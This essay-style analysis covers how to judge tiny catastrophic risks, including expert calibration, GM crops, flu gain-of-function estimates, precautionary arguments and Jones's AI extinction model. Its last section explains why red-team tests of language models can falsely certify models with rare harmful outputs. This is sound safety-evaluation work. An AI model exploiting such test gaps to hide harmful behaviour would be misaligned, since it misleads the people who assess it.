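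Adding experts who share a blind spot helps as little as adding safety arguments that rely on the same faulty measurement. Suppose a technology has a flaw, and there is a 5% chance that it lies in something the whole field has overlooked. Then the chance that every expert misses it is at least 5%, whether 20 or 2,000 are consulted.

The same problem affects numerical estimates. Suppose n experts estimate a quantity, their errors have the same variance, and any two errors have a correlation of r. The variance of their average is the variance for one expert multiplied by (1 + (n − 1)r)/n. For independent experts, the multiplier would be 1 divided by their number, so the panel is worth

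n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent experts.

| Correlation between errors | Worth of 20 experts | Worth of 1,000 experts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Experts' judgments are probably highly correlated in small fields, where people learn from the same textbooks and use the same data. People who think a technology is dangerous may also avoid working on it, which makes agreement among the rest less informative. If these effects raised the chance of agreement in flawed cases from 5% to 50%, agreement would only reduce the 1% risk to about 0.5%.

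### Testing the experts

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining and combining probabilities from experts. In Roger Cooke's method, experts first answer calibration questions whose answers only the organisers know. Their performance determines how much weight their other answers receive. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), for example, tested experts on past changes in food prices before using their forecasts of future ones.

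For each question, the expert gives a low value, a middle value and a high value. The truth should fall below the low value 5% of the time and above the high value 5% of the time, and the middle value should be too high as often as it is too low. The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance.

With 20 questions, the truth should fall outside a good expert's range about twice. If it falls outside four times, twice on each side, the expert scores about 0.62. An expert who misses ten times, five on each side, scores about 0.00014. Cooke multiplies this score by a measure of how narrow the ranges are, so that experts gain nothing by giving uselessly wide ones. The expert who missed ten times would have almost no influence on the combined forecast, even with much narrower ranges.

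*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes a comparison by Cooke and Goossens in which this weighting beat a simple average in 44 of 45 studies. However, they scored both approaches with Cooke's own formula, using the same questions that had set the weights. Colson and Cooke ran a fairer test in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017), using some questions to set the weights and the rest to score the forecasts. Cooke's weighting still won in 26 of 33 studies because its forecasts were much more precise, although they were somewhat less well calibrated than those of the simple average. That may be acceptable for forecasts of food prices, but it is worrying for forecasts of disasters, because a narrower range may leave out the extreme outcome that matters most.

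The scores are themselves uncertain. Bolger and Rowe, whose criticism appears in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020), argue that ten questions are too few to show whether an expert is well calibrated. They calculate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. The standard score also treats the questions as independent, although one fuel shortage could change many food prices at once. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction.

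Experts who are well calibrated on ordinary questions may not be well calibrated on an event nobody has seen. Food experts have watched many prices rise and learned from their mistakes, but engineers who have never seen a million linked implants fail together have had no such practice. Twenty questions can show that someone's ranges are too narrow, but testing whether an expert's "one in a million" is accurate would take millions of comparable cases. The organisers must also know the answers to the test questions, so they cannot ask about a danger that the whole field has missed.

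### Genetically modified crops

In January 2015 the Pew Research Center reported that 88% of the members of a large American scientific association thought genetically modified (GM) foods were generally safe to eat, compared with 37% of American adults. The same month, Hilbeck and colleagues published *No scientific consensus on GMO safety*, a statement that about 300 researchers had signed. It argued that the evidence was too scarce and contradictory to conclude either that GM crops were safe or that they were unsafe.

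In *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), a committee of the US National Academies found no substantiated evidence that foods from the GM crops then on sale were riskier to eat than foods from conventional crops. The committee reviewed chemical analyses, animal feeding studies and disease statistics. People in the United States and Canada had eaten GM food since the mid-1990s, while people in Western Europe had eaten little, yet the committee saw no difference in long-term disease trends that it could attribute to GM food.

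These conclusions conflict less than they seem to. The Academies compared existing GM foods with conventional ones and found no sign of extra harm, while the signatories wanted proof that GM organisms in general are safe. The Academies have the better case on whether the GM foods already on sale are as safe to eat as conventional ones, because several kinds of evidence support their conclusion. Even so, national statistics could reveal only a large effect on a common disease, not a rare reaction.

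Studies of eating GM food also provide little evidence about whether GM crops could damage ecosystems. A protein may be harmless to people and still harm insects, and a gene that is safe to eat may spread to wild plants. The Academies examined environmental effects separately and found no conclusive evidence that GM crops had caused problems, but they warned that long-term changes are hard to assess. They also reported that many farmers who planted crops that tolerate the weedkiller glyphosate had relied on it so heavily that resistant weeds spread and became a serious problem. In 1997 Monsanto scientists had argued in the journal *Weed Technology* that such resistance was unlikely to become common.

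The committee's independence was also in dispute. Krimsky and Schwab (2017) reported in *PLOS ONE* that six of its 20 members had financial conflicts of interest that the Academies' report had not disclosed. The Academies replied that all members had complied with their rules. The conflicts weaken any argument that rests only on the committee's authority, but they do not refute the findings, which others can check against the published studies.

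### Making flu viruses more transmissible

Flu experts have disagreed openly about the safety of some of their own experiments. In 2011 a controversy began over two projects that altered H5N1 bird flu to spread through the air between ferrets. Supporters hoped to learn which natural mutations to watch for, while critics feared that an altered virus might escape and start a pandemic. The White House paused funding for such work in October 2014. The pause affected 18 projects, seven of which later received exemptions, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

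In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) supported the pause and estimated the risk. American high-containment laboratories had reported four accidental infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% a year per laboratory. Models gave a 5% to 60% chance that an infected worker would start an outbreak that nobody could contain. Multiplying these figures gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year. Using assumptions about how many people the virus would infect and kill, Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year.

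Through an arithmetic slip, the paper gives 2 million deaths as the lowest toll of a pandemic. Its own assumptions imply about 17 million, which is consistent with the figure of 2,000 expected deaths.

Fouchier, who had led one of the two ferret projects, in Rotterdam, replied in defense of this research in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015). He calculated that an infection in the Rotterdam laboratory would spread beyond the infected worker less than once in 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby's upper estimate is about 40 million times higher. Both estimates start from the same infection reports, so the whole gap can be traced.

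| Change that Fouchier made | Basis | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| Counting only infections with viruses | None reported, treated as fewer than one instead of four | 4 times |
| Calculating risk per worker | 10 workers, where the average laboratory had 34 | 3.4 times |
| Sealed cabinets, training and work in pairs | Assumption | 10 times |
| Vaccinating staff | 65% effective | 2.9 times |
| Giving antiviral drugs after exposure | 80% effective | 5 times |
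| Less virus released by vaccinated, treated staff | Assumption | 100 times |
| Quarantine | One contact at most instead of about 100 | 100 times |
| Virus adapted to ferrets, not people | Assumption | 2 times |

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, called the tenfold reduction arbitrary. They estimated that vaccines and drugs would make an infected worker five to eight times less infectious, not 100 times. They added that many staff counted in the original infection figures already had vaccines and prompt treatment, so Fouchier had counted those protections twice. The absence of virus infections also gave little support for a lower rate, because by the rule of three it is compatible with a rate of up to one in 680 per laboratory-year, close to the one in 511 that they had used.

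Several of Fouchier's safeguards could also fail together. In three accidents at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, staff sent out dangerous material that they believed was harmless or uncontaminated. The original laboratory's precautions cannot protect people who receive such material elsewhere. Even inside the laboratory, drugs and quarantine work only if someone notices the exposure. If one exposure in ten goes unnoticed, the two together can reduce the risk by at most a factor of ten, but Fouchier's figures imply a factor of 500.

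Fouchier was right that the risk at an average laboratory is a poor guide to the risk at one where staff handle viruses through gloves in airtight boxes. Lipsitch and Inglesby agreed that an assessment should allow for this, and acknowledged that a virus that spreads between ferrets might not spread between people. But that possibility also weakens the case for the research, because mutations found in ferrets would then be a poor guide to the next pandemic.

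Fouchier's figure of one in 33 billion years also doesn't account for the chance that his reasoning is wrong. Suppose there is a 1% chance that it is badly wrong, and that the risk would then be one in 10,000 per year, the lowest estimate from Lipsitch and Inglesby. The overall risk would be about one in a million per year, more than 30,000 times Fouchier's figure.

Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted assessors with no personal stake. The National Institutes of Health hired a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, to assess the risks and benefits. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports that Gryphon's work suggested a 0.002% to 0.1% yearly chance that an accident in such research in the United States would cause a global pandemic. Even if 100 laboratories shared the lowest of these risks equally, each would carry thousands of times the risk that Fouchier calculated. Gryphon's Ritterson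 and Casagrande called for more research on preventing laboratory accidents in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* (2017).

Government policy on gain-of-function research has changed several times without settling the probability. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) reports that new guidance in 2017 allowed agencies to fund such work after a special review. A broader policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but on 5 May the White House ordered that it be revised or replaced.

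The U.S. government issued the replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), in July 2026. It bans federal funding for research that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of several ways, if the result could seriously harm society. Borderline projects must go to an independent body whose members have no conflicts of interest. The policy sets no numerical limit on risk. Research has the potential for a dangerous result if relevant experts would expect that result with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results they consider possible but highly unlikely. An experiment with a one in 1,000 chance of creating a pandemic virus might therefore escape review, depending on how experts read those words.

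Critics on both sides object to the rules' vagueness. In SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, Lipsitch warns that officials could apply the rules too loosely or too strictly. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University expects them to discourage all kinds of infectious disease research. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) argues that stopping some of the research would weaken the country's response to future outbreaks.

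### The case for deferring to experts

Experts make mistakes, but people outside the field usually do worse. Cooke and Goossens gave technical questions to experienced teachers at a training institution and to their students, and the teachers were better calibrated and more precise. Confidence is also an unreliable sign of knowledge. In a 2019 study of attitudes to GM food, Fernbach and colleagues found that the strongest opponents scored lowest on a test of scientific knowledge but rated their own understanding highest.

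Dissent can also be manufactured. In 1969 an executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote that doubt was the company's "product", because it could compete with the evidence that smoking caused disease. Even sincere dissent is easy to exaggerate. The world has several million researchers, so a petition for a view that one in 10,000 of them holds could still collect hundreds of signatures.

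Requiring all experts to agree would give each one a veto. If each of 100 experts had an independent 1% chance of objecting to a perfectly safe technology, they would all approve it only 37% of the time. A company could also block a rival's product by paying one scientist to object.

These are good reasons for most people to accept what specialists say about how a technology works and what harm they have observed. But they do not justify inferring "the chance is below one in a billion" from "we know of no way this could happen". The specialists may be the best judges available and still lack the evidence for such a figure.

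### Checks on a consensus

A reader who cannot follow the technical argument can still find out which question the experts answered. The scientists in Pew's survey judged whether GM foods were safe to eat, so their answers should not reassure someone worried about harm to wild plants. If experts say only that a technology is "safe", it helps to ask what harm they considered, over what period and compared with what.

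Counting separate sources of evidence is more useful than counting the experts who agree. Fouchier and his critics used the same infection reports, so if they had agreed, an error in those reports would have misled them both. Agreement is also stronger evidence when the experts gave their views privately before hearing anyone else's.

An expert's stake in the outcome matters most where the argument depends on judgement. Fouchier disclosed funding for this kind of research and a related patent, so his round factors of 10 and 100 deserve close scrutiny. Lipsitch and Inglesby had publicly opposed the experiments, so their assumptions deserve the same scrutiny. Employment can matter as much as money. Most of the people who wrote CERN's collider report worked at CERN. NASA's managers, who had a Shuttle programme to defend, gave far lower estimates of risk than its engineers did.

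Finally, a team should have had the job of finding flaws, with enough time and access to do it. If the team would catch nine out of ten fatal flaws and finds none, the 0.05% risk that remained after the experts agreed falls to about 0.005%. If the team shares the experts' blind spot and would catch only one in ten, finding none lowers the risk only to about 0.045%.

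## Does the possibility of ruin outweigh any benefit?

Even when experts agree that a technology is safe and a team of critics has found no flaw, some chance of disaster remains. People usually weigh that chance against the benefit. Taleb, Read and colleagues argue in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) that people should not make this trade-off when the disaster could ruin humanity or the living world as a whole.

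Taleb and colleagues treat ruin as an absorbing state, which a process can enter but never leave. Even small risks of entering such a state add up if people keep taking them. Taleb and colleagues also measure harm by how long the destruction lasts. Ruin lasts forever, so they count its harm as effectively infinite. Any nonzero probability multiplied by an infinite harm is infinite, so on their argument no finite benefit can outweigh the risk.

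Evidence of ruin also comes too late to use. Taleb and colleagues therefore put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity, who must show with near-certainty that it is safe.

### Do small risks add up to certainty?

Suppose an activity has a one in 10,000 chance of ruin each time.

| Exposures | Chance of surviving them all |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 37% |
| 50,000 | 0.7% |
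| 100,000 | About 1 in 22,000 |

Someone who accepts one risk because it is small has the same reason to accept every similar risk that follows. Taleb and colleagues are right that the real choice is often whether to keep taking such risks.

Ruin becomes certain, however, only if the risks do not shrink fast enough. If they are p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, the chance of surviving all of them is

(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃) × …

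If no single risk makes ruin certain and the sum of the risks is finite, the chance of surviving forever stays above zero. For example, if the first risk is one in 10,000 and each later one is 1% smaller than the one before, the risks add up to 1%, and the chance of surviving forever is about 99%. A society that keeps making its technology safer in this way could in principle take risks indefinitely.

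Even if ruin is certain eventually, it may be too distant to matter. If the risk is one in 10,000 on the first exposure, one in 20,000 on the second, one in 30,000 on the third and so on, the sum of the risks grows without limit, so ruin is eventually certain. But the chance of survival falls to one half only after about 10^3010 exposures.

The argument also applies to doing nothing. If natural events have a constant one in a million chance per year of ending humanity, we have a 37% chance of lasting a million years, even if we never build anything new. Taleb and colleagues treat natural risks as practically zero because the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations over 3 billion years. This survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because people could not have observed any other outcome.

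### Infinite cost and the dangers of inaction

Treating ruin as an infinite loss makes it impossible to compare dangerous options by their expected loss. Suppose one plan has a 10% chance of causing extinction and another has a one in a billion chance. Both have an infinite expected loss, so the calculation gives no reason to prefer the second. Someone who defends this approach could add a rule to always choose the option with the lowest chance of ruin and use benefits only to break ties. Society would then have to spend nearly all its income if doing so slightly reduced a one in a trillion risk.

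Ruin would be an enormous loss, but a finite one if humanity would have ended eventually anyway. If the natural extinction risk is one in a million per year, extinction today would shorten humanity's future by a million years on average.

The best-known objection to strong forms of precaution comes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argues in *Laws of Fear* and elsewhere that they forbid every option, including regulation and doing nothing, because every option carries some risk. A ban on nuclear power, for example, may lead to more coal burning, which kills people through air pollution and warms the climate. He thinks people miss the contradiction because they notice some risks and overlook others. Sunstein still supports special precautions against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate.

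Taleb and colleagues reply that their principle covers only harm that can spread through a whole system. A pedestrian who misjudges the traffic, for example, does not cause everyone else to be run over. They would allow nuclear power on a small scale, after a careful comparison of costs and benefits, because an accident does limited damage. They also exclude vaccines from the principle. They would severely restrict GM crops because the genes can spread to wild plants and the products reach almost everyone's food. They compare the argument that such crops could prevent famine to urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty.

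This restriction answers the complaint that precaution would stop people from crossing the road, but it does not help when inaction could also end in ruin. On the blog Conjectures and Refutations, Alan Forrester's *Criticising Taleb's Precautionary Principle Paper* borrows the physicist David Deutsch's argument that existing knowledge may contain errors that could destroy civilisation, and that people can correct them only by creating new knowledge. Taleb and colleagues generally prefer removing dangerous activities to adding new interventions, which may have dangers of their own. That is sensible advice about many human-made risks, but removing an activity would not stop an approaching asteroid.

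### One person over time and many people at once

If 10,000 people each take a one in 10,000 risk of death once, about one of them will die, but a single person who takes that risk 10,000 times will probably die. An average over a group can therefore be a poor guide to what happens to one person or one planet over time.

Peters and Adamou (2018), in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, illustrate this with a bet on a fair coin. Heads increases the gambler's wealth by 50%, and tails reduces it by 40%. Averaged over many gamblers, wealth grows by 5% a round:

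(1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05

If each toss of a fair coin multiplies a gambler's wealth by 1.5 on heads and by 0.6 on tails, one head and one tail together multiply it by 0.9, a loss of about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, gamblers who each started with $100 have about $13,000 on average, but the median gambler has 52 cents. Only about 14% are ahead, and the average is high because a few of them win enormous amounts.

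Peters and Adamou call a process ergodic when its average over time equals its average across many hypothetical gamblers. They argue that an individual should usually maximise growth over time, because nobody receives the average across gamblers.

Most economists would also reject the repeated bet. Since the eighteenth century they have distinguished money from utility, the value a person gets from it. If utility is the logarithm of wealth, the average change per round is

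(ln 1.5 + ln 0.6) / 2 ≈ −0.053

so a person who maximises expected utility refuses. Peters and Adamou accept this match, and argue that growth over time explains why the logarithm is the right choice here.

Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, answer that expected utility needs no assumption about time, since it applies equally well to a one-time choice. They also offer a counterexample in which a person with $10,000 must choose between two three-round processes. The first divides the person's wealth by 1,000 every round, leaving less than a cent. The second normally multiplies it by ten every round, but each round has a one in 10,000 chance of instead dividing it by a number with 200,000 zeros. More than 99.9% of the time, the second process leaves the person with $10 million, yet the first has the higher average growth rate.

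Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, complains that ergodicity economics has produced few testable predictions. Peters and Adamou describe one such prediction, that people's attitudes to risk should depend on how their wealth grows, and cite experiments that support it.

The counterexample matters for ruin because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Maximising average growth therefore means treating total loss as infinitely bad, which is the same flaw as in the original argument. Peters and his colleagues have a good point about risks that people take repeatedly, but a one-off choice still requires comparing probabilities, losses and benefits.

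### A finite loss

If ruin has a finite cost L and the activity has a benefit B, a simple rule is to accept a risk p only if

p × L < B

Here p must include the chance that the safety argument is wrong, and must cover all planned uses.

Suppose a technology would save 8 million lives but might cause human extinction. The largest acceptable extinction risk depends on whose lives count. The table assumes 8 billion people alive now and 100 million births a year in the future.

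| People included in the loss | Size of the loss | Largest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone alive now | 8 billion | 1 in 1,000 |
| Also everyone born in the next 1,000 years | 108 billion | 1 in 13,500 |
| Also everyone born in the next million years | 100 trillion | 1 in 12.5 million |
| The same, with each year's births counting 1% less than the last | 18 billion | 1 in 2,250 |

Giving future people equal weight makes the limit thousands of times stricter, though not zero. But future people may also benefit. If the technology saved the same fraction of lives in every generation, the benefit would grow in proportion to the loss, and the limit would hardly depend on how long humanity lasted.

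### The dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the economist Martin Weitzman (2009) found that an infinite loss can also arise from ordinary economic assumptions. Nobody knows exactly how widely the possible outcomes vary, so analysts must estimate the spread from limited data. Averaging over the possible spreads turns a thin-tailed bell curve into a fat-tailed one.

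Let s be the severity of a disaster, with each extra unit dividing people's consumption by about 2.7. If severity has a fat-tailed distribution, the probability of severity s falls only as fast as some power of s, such as 1/s^10. But people value a little extra consumption more as they become poorer, and on a standard assumption that value grows as e^s. With 1/s^10, the product of the probability and the value is about 0.000002 at a severity of 10, but 53,000 at a severity of 50, and it keeps growing. Its sum over all severities is infinite, and remains so after any finite amount of data.

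Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem, described it as a "generalized precautionary principle", and used climate change as the main example. Weitzman inferred from 22 studies that there was about a 5% chance that a doubling of carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet by more than 7°C. After including gases released from thawing soils, Weitzman gave an admittedly crude estimate of a 1% chance of more than 20°C. Later research narrowed the range, and in 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change judged the direct effect of a doubling very likely to be between 2°C and 5°C.

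William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economics of climate change, replied in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) that a fat tail alone is not enough for the theorem to hold. The tail must be very fat or people must be very averse to risk, and utility must also fall without limit as consumption approaches zero. This condition on utility has absurd results. If deflecting an asteroid cost $10 trillion, society would have to pay even if the chance of a collision were one in 10^1,000,000.

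Nordhaus also points out that the theorem includes no policies. If no policy could prevent the very worst outcomes, those outcomes are no reason to prefer one policy to another. In data on past economic disasters, Nordhaus found no tail fat enough for the theorem to apply. However, those data come from societies that survived, so they are a poor guide to disasters that would leave nobody to record them.

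Weitzman had already answered an earlier critique by Nordhaus. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), he replied that economists can easily remove the infinity, but their answer will then depend on how they remove it. For example, if there is a one in 200 chance of a catastrophe that ends civilisation, and society values civilisation at 1,000 years of consumption per person, Weitzman's formula implies that society should give up as much as 83% of its consumption to remove the risk. At 100 years, roughly the value people put on their own lives in Weitzman's sources, the figure is 33%.

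Nordhaus is right that the theorem does not justify unlimited spending. Weitzman's point about sensitivity still holds, because replacing infinity with a large number leaves people to argue about how large the number should be. Weitzman also conceded that a literal reading might stop all progress, and that remedies such as nuclear power and deliberately cooling the planet may have fat tails of their own.

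### Economic growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk people should accept in return for faster growth. He supposes that AI raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. He made up the 1% risk to show how the trade-off works.

In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times average consumption. A 1% risk of extinction is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption. That is less than the 10% gain from growth, so it is worth running the AI for another year. As people grow richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to their consumption. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten times consumption, because the 1% risk is then as bad as losing the 10% gain.

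How soon they reach that point depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number called γ. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, without limit, but if γ is 2, well-being has a ceiling. In Jones's units, an average American's well-being is now 6, and infinite consumption would raise that only to 7.

If the annual risk of extinction is 1% and γ is 1, people should run the AI for 40 years, which makes them 55 times richer but has a one in three chance of killing everyone. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when consumption has risen 57% and the chance of extinction has reached 4%. If the annual risk is 2%, they should never start, whether γ is 1 or 2, because the risk is as bad as losing 12% of consumption.

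In a second model, the whole risk comes at once when people adopt the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average. The table gives the largest risk of extinction worth taking.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and 200-year lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and 200-year lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
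| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

With γ at 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a few per cent risk of ruin. Longer lives justify a much higher risk, because extra years of life do not lose value the way extra consumption does.

Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. In one such calculation with γ = 2, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% when the only benefit is infinite consumption. When lifespans also double, it raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because every later generation gains the extra years.

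These limits assume that the only choice is between using the AI now and never using it. Jones notes that it may be better to wait while research makes the AI safer. In the second model, with γ at 2 and 10% growth, a 4% risk is just worth taking, but waiting ten years would be better if it cut the risk to 1%. The model also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people would disagree and demand stricter limits.

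### Rules that regulators use

The precautionary principle in international law is much weaker than the version Taleb and colleagues defend. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty should not delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This lets governments act before they have proof, but does not require them to ban everything unproven. The European Union's treaties base environmental policy on the principle, but the European Commission's 2000 guidance calls for proportionate measures and an examination of costs and benefits. In a 2002 case about antibiotics in animal feed, a European court ruled that authorities could not act on a purely hypothetical risk.

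The Philippine Supreme Court went further in 2015, when it stopped field trials of a GM aubergine on precautionary grounds. Taleb, Bar-Yam and colleagues list the case in *The Precautionary Principle* as an application of their principle. The court set its ruling aside the next year because the trials had already ended.

Laws on medicines and pesticides go beyond the Rio Declaration by making companies show that a product is safe enough before they sell it. This burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive, but not how much evidence a company needs. A law that required proof that a risk was below one in a billion would ban most new technologies, because no feasible test could provide that proof.

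Other regulators set fixed limits. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) treats an industrial risk to a member of the public as intolerable if it is above one in 10,000 a year, and as broadly acceptable if it is below one in a million. Fixed limits are clear and easy to enforce, but a limit set for one person's risk can be far too high for a danger to everyone. If a technology had a one in a million chance per year of causing extinction, each person's risk would be only just too high for the HSE to call broadly acceptable. Yet the expected number of deaths would be 8,000 a year, not counting future generations.

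Under a separate HSE guideline, an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its probability is above one in 5,000 a year. For an accident that kills 8 billion people, the same expected number of deaths gives a limit of about one in 800 billion a year. Kent used similar reasoning about colliders and reached an even stricter limit.

When a risk falls between the HSE's two limits for individuals, companies must make it "as low as reasonably practicable". A 1949 British court ruling requires a company to take a safety measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. A measure that halved the one in a million extinction risk would save an expected 4,000 lives a year. At £2 million a life, that is worth £8 billion, so the company would have to spend at least that much if necessary.

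This rule pushes companies to keep improving safety after they have met the limit. But it would also allow the remaining risk if every further measure were too expensive. For a risk of ruin, regulators would therefore also need to set a strict limit on the risk to society as a whole and be willing to refuse activities that cannot meet it.

### Values and probabilities

People can agree on the probability of extinction and still disagree about whether to accept a technology. Suppose a technology would save a million lives a year and everyone put its total risk of causing extinction at one in a million. Taleb and colleagues would still reject it, but it would almost certainly be acceptable under Jones's method. More research on the technology would not settle this, because the dispute is about how bad extinction is compared with other losses.

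The disagreement between Taleb and Weitzman over GM crops is different. Both take fat tails and irreversible harm very seriously, but Weitzman considered a GM disaster extremely unlikely because countless genetic combinations have already arisen in nature, and genes that people select for farming seldom help a plant survive in the wild. Taleb and colleagues answer that natural selection tests each change slowly and locally, while farmers can plant an engineered crop across the world within years. Better evidence about how these genes spread could reduce the disagreement.

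The climate economists Nordhaus and Weitzman disagreed about the probability of extreme warming and how much harm it would do. In Jones's model, raising the annual extinction risk from 1% to 2% is a change in the facts, while raising γ from 1 to 2 partly reflects a judgement about what wealth is worth. Either change can turn a decision to proceed into one to stop early or never begin.

### Who may impose the risk?

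Taleb and colleagues leave individuals free to risk their own ruin, but hold that policymakers have a duty to protect society as a whole. This distinction holds without assuming that ruin is infinitely bad, because nobody can refuse a risk of human extinction that someone else creates, and people not yet born cannot object to it.

Legal liability also fails as a safeguard against extinction. Companies have a reason to prevent ordinary accidents because courts can order them to compensate the victims. No court would remain after extinction, so companies have too little reason to take that loss into account.

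Suppose a project would earn its developer $1 billion and has a one in 100,000 chance of killing everyone. Jones values a life in the United States at about $10 million. At that rate, each person should receive $100 for accepting the risk, which comes to $800 billion for the whole world. Even at a hundredth of that rate, the total would be $8 billion, eight times the developer's earnings.

The acceptable risk also depends on how much a person consumes. With γ at 2, Jones's formula implies that someone with average American consumption should accept an extinction risk of up to 1.7% a year in return for 10% growth. Someone with half that consumption should accept up to 4%, and someone with twice as much only 0.8%. A poor country that accepted the technology would impose the risk on everyone else, but a rich country's refusal would deny poorer people a gamble they might want.

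If each developer decides alone whether to go ahead, the outcome tends to depend on the most optimistic one. If ten developers each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging a ruinous technology to be safe, there is a 40% chance that at least one will go ahead. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. Requiring everyone's consent would be too restrictive, since any one person could veto the technology.

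The limit is easiest to justify if public institutions that answer to the people at risk set it before anyone has a finished product to defend. For a risk to all of humanity, countries would have to agree on the limit, because no national government represents everyone who could die.

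## Can tests bound the rate of rare dangerous behaviour in AI models?

A limit on risk is useful only if someone can check whether a technology meets it. Developers mostly check AI language models, the systems behind chatbots, by giving them test prompts and counting the bad answers. The models' output is partly random, so a model that answers a prompt safely once may answer the same prompt unsafely another time.

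*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants. The best five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but on average they answered all four variants correctly four times each in only 86% of the groups.

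If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, a model would get all 16 right only about 61% of the time. The real figure is higher because failures cluster on particular questions. In one group, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant but seldom failed the other three. We therefore learn less about a model's overall failure rate from repeating a question than from asking a new one.

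The researchers kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had answered wrongly, so these rates don't show how often models fail in ordinary use. Miscounting mugs is also harmless, whereas dangerous behaviour would have to be far rarer than a 3% error rate to be acceptable in a model with millions of users. Such low rates are much harder to measure.

### False certification

Before releasing a model, developers try to provoke harmful answers from it, a practice called red-teaming. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates the probability of false certification, which occurs when a model with an unacceptable rate of harmful answers produces none during the test. If the harm rate is p and the test uses n independent prompts, this probability is (1 − p)^n, the formula behind the rule of three.

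StrongREJECT, a public test set, has 313 prompts. If a model responds harmfully to one prompt in 1,000, the probability of seeing no harmful responses in the test is 0.999^313, or 73%.

| True harm rate | Chance that 313 prompts miss it | Clean tests needed to cut that chance to 5% | Clean tests needed to shift the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 100 | 4% | 299 | 458 |
| One in 1,000 | 73% | 2,995 | 4,602 |
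| One in 10,000 | 97% | 29,956 | 46,049 |
| One in 100,000 | 99.7% | 299,572 | 460,514 |

The last column is for someone unsure whether a model's harm rate is the stated rate or half of it. It gives the number of clean tests that would multiply the odds of the lower rate against the higher one by ten.

Kaur reviewed eight public test sets with 250 to 2,100 prompts each. Seven are large enough to meet the 5% standard for a harm rate of one in 100, so Kaur rejects the view that such tests are worthless. None is large enough for a rate of one in 1,000. As with the certified implants, the chance of false certification is the chance that a dangerous model passes, not the chance that a passing model is dangerous.

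Kaur assumes that a developer can afford at most 100,000 independent prompts. If the harm rate is below about one in 72,000, a test of that size that finds no harm cannot double the odds in favour of the safer model. The limit of 100,000 is a judgement about cost, but ten times as many prompts would lower the threshold only to about one in 720,000.

For harms below the boundary, Kaur wants developers to stop asking for larger test sets and rely on other evidence. The paper mentions studies of a model's internal workings, trials of how much a model helps people do harm, and structured expert judgement, but does not establish how much weight each deserves or which evidence would be enough.

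Real test sets provide weaker evidence than the table suggests, because many of their prompts are variations on a few templates. If 520 prompts come in groups of 25 and the results within a group have a correlation of 0.1, they provide only about as much information as 153 independent prompts. A correlation of 0.1 is realistic, since Kelly and colleagues found correlations of 0.09 to 0.20 within their groups for the 12 best models.

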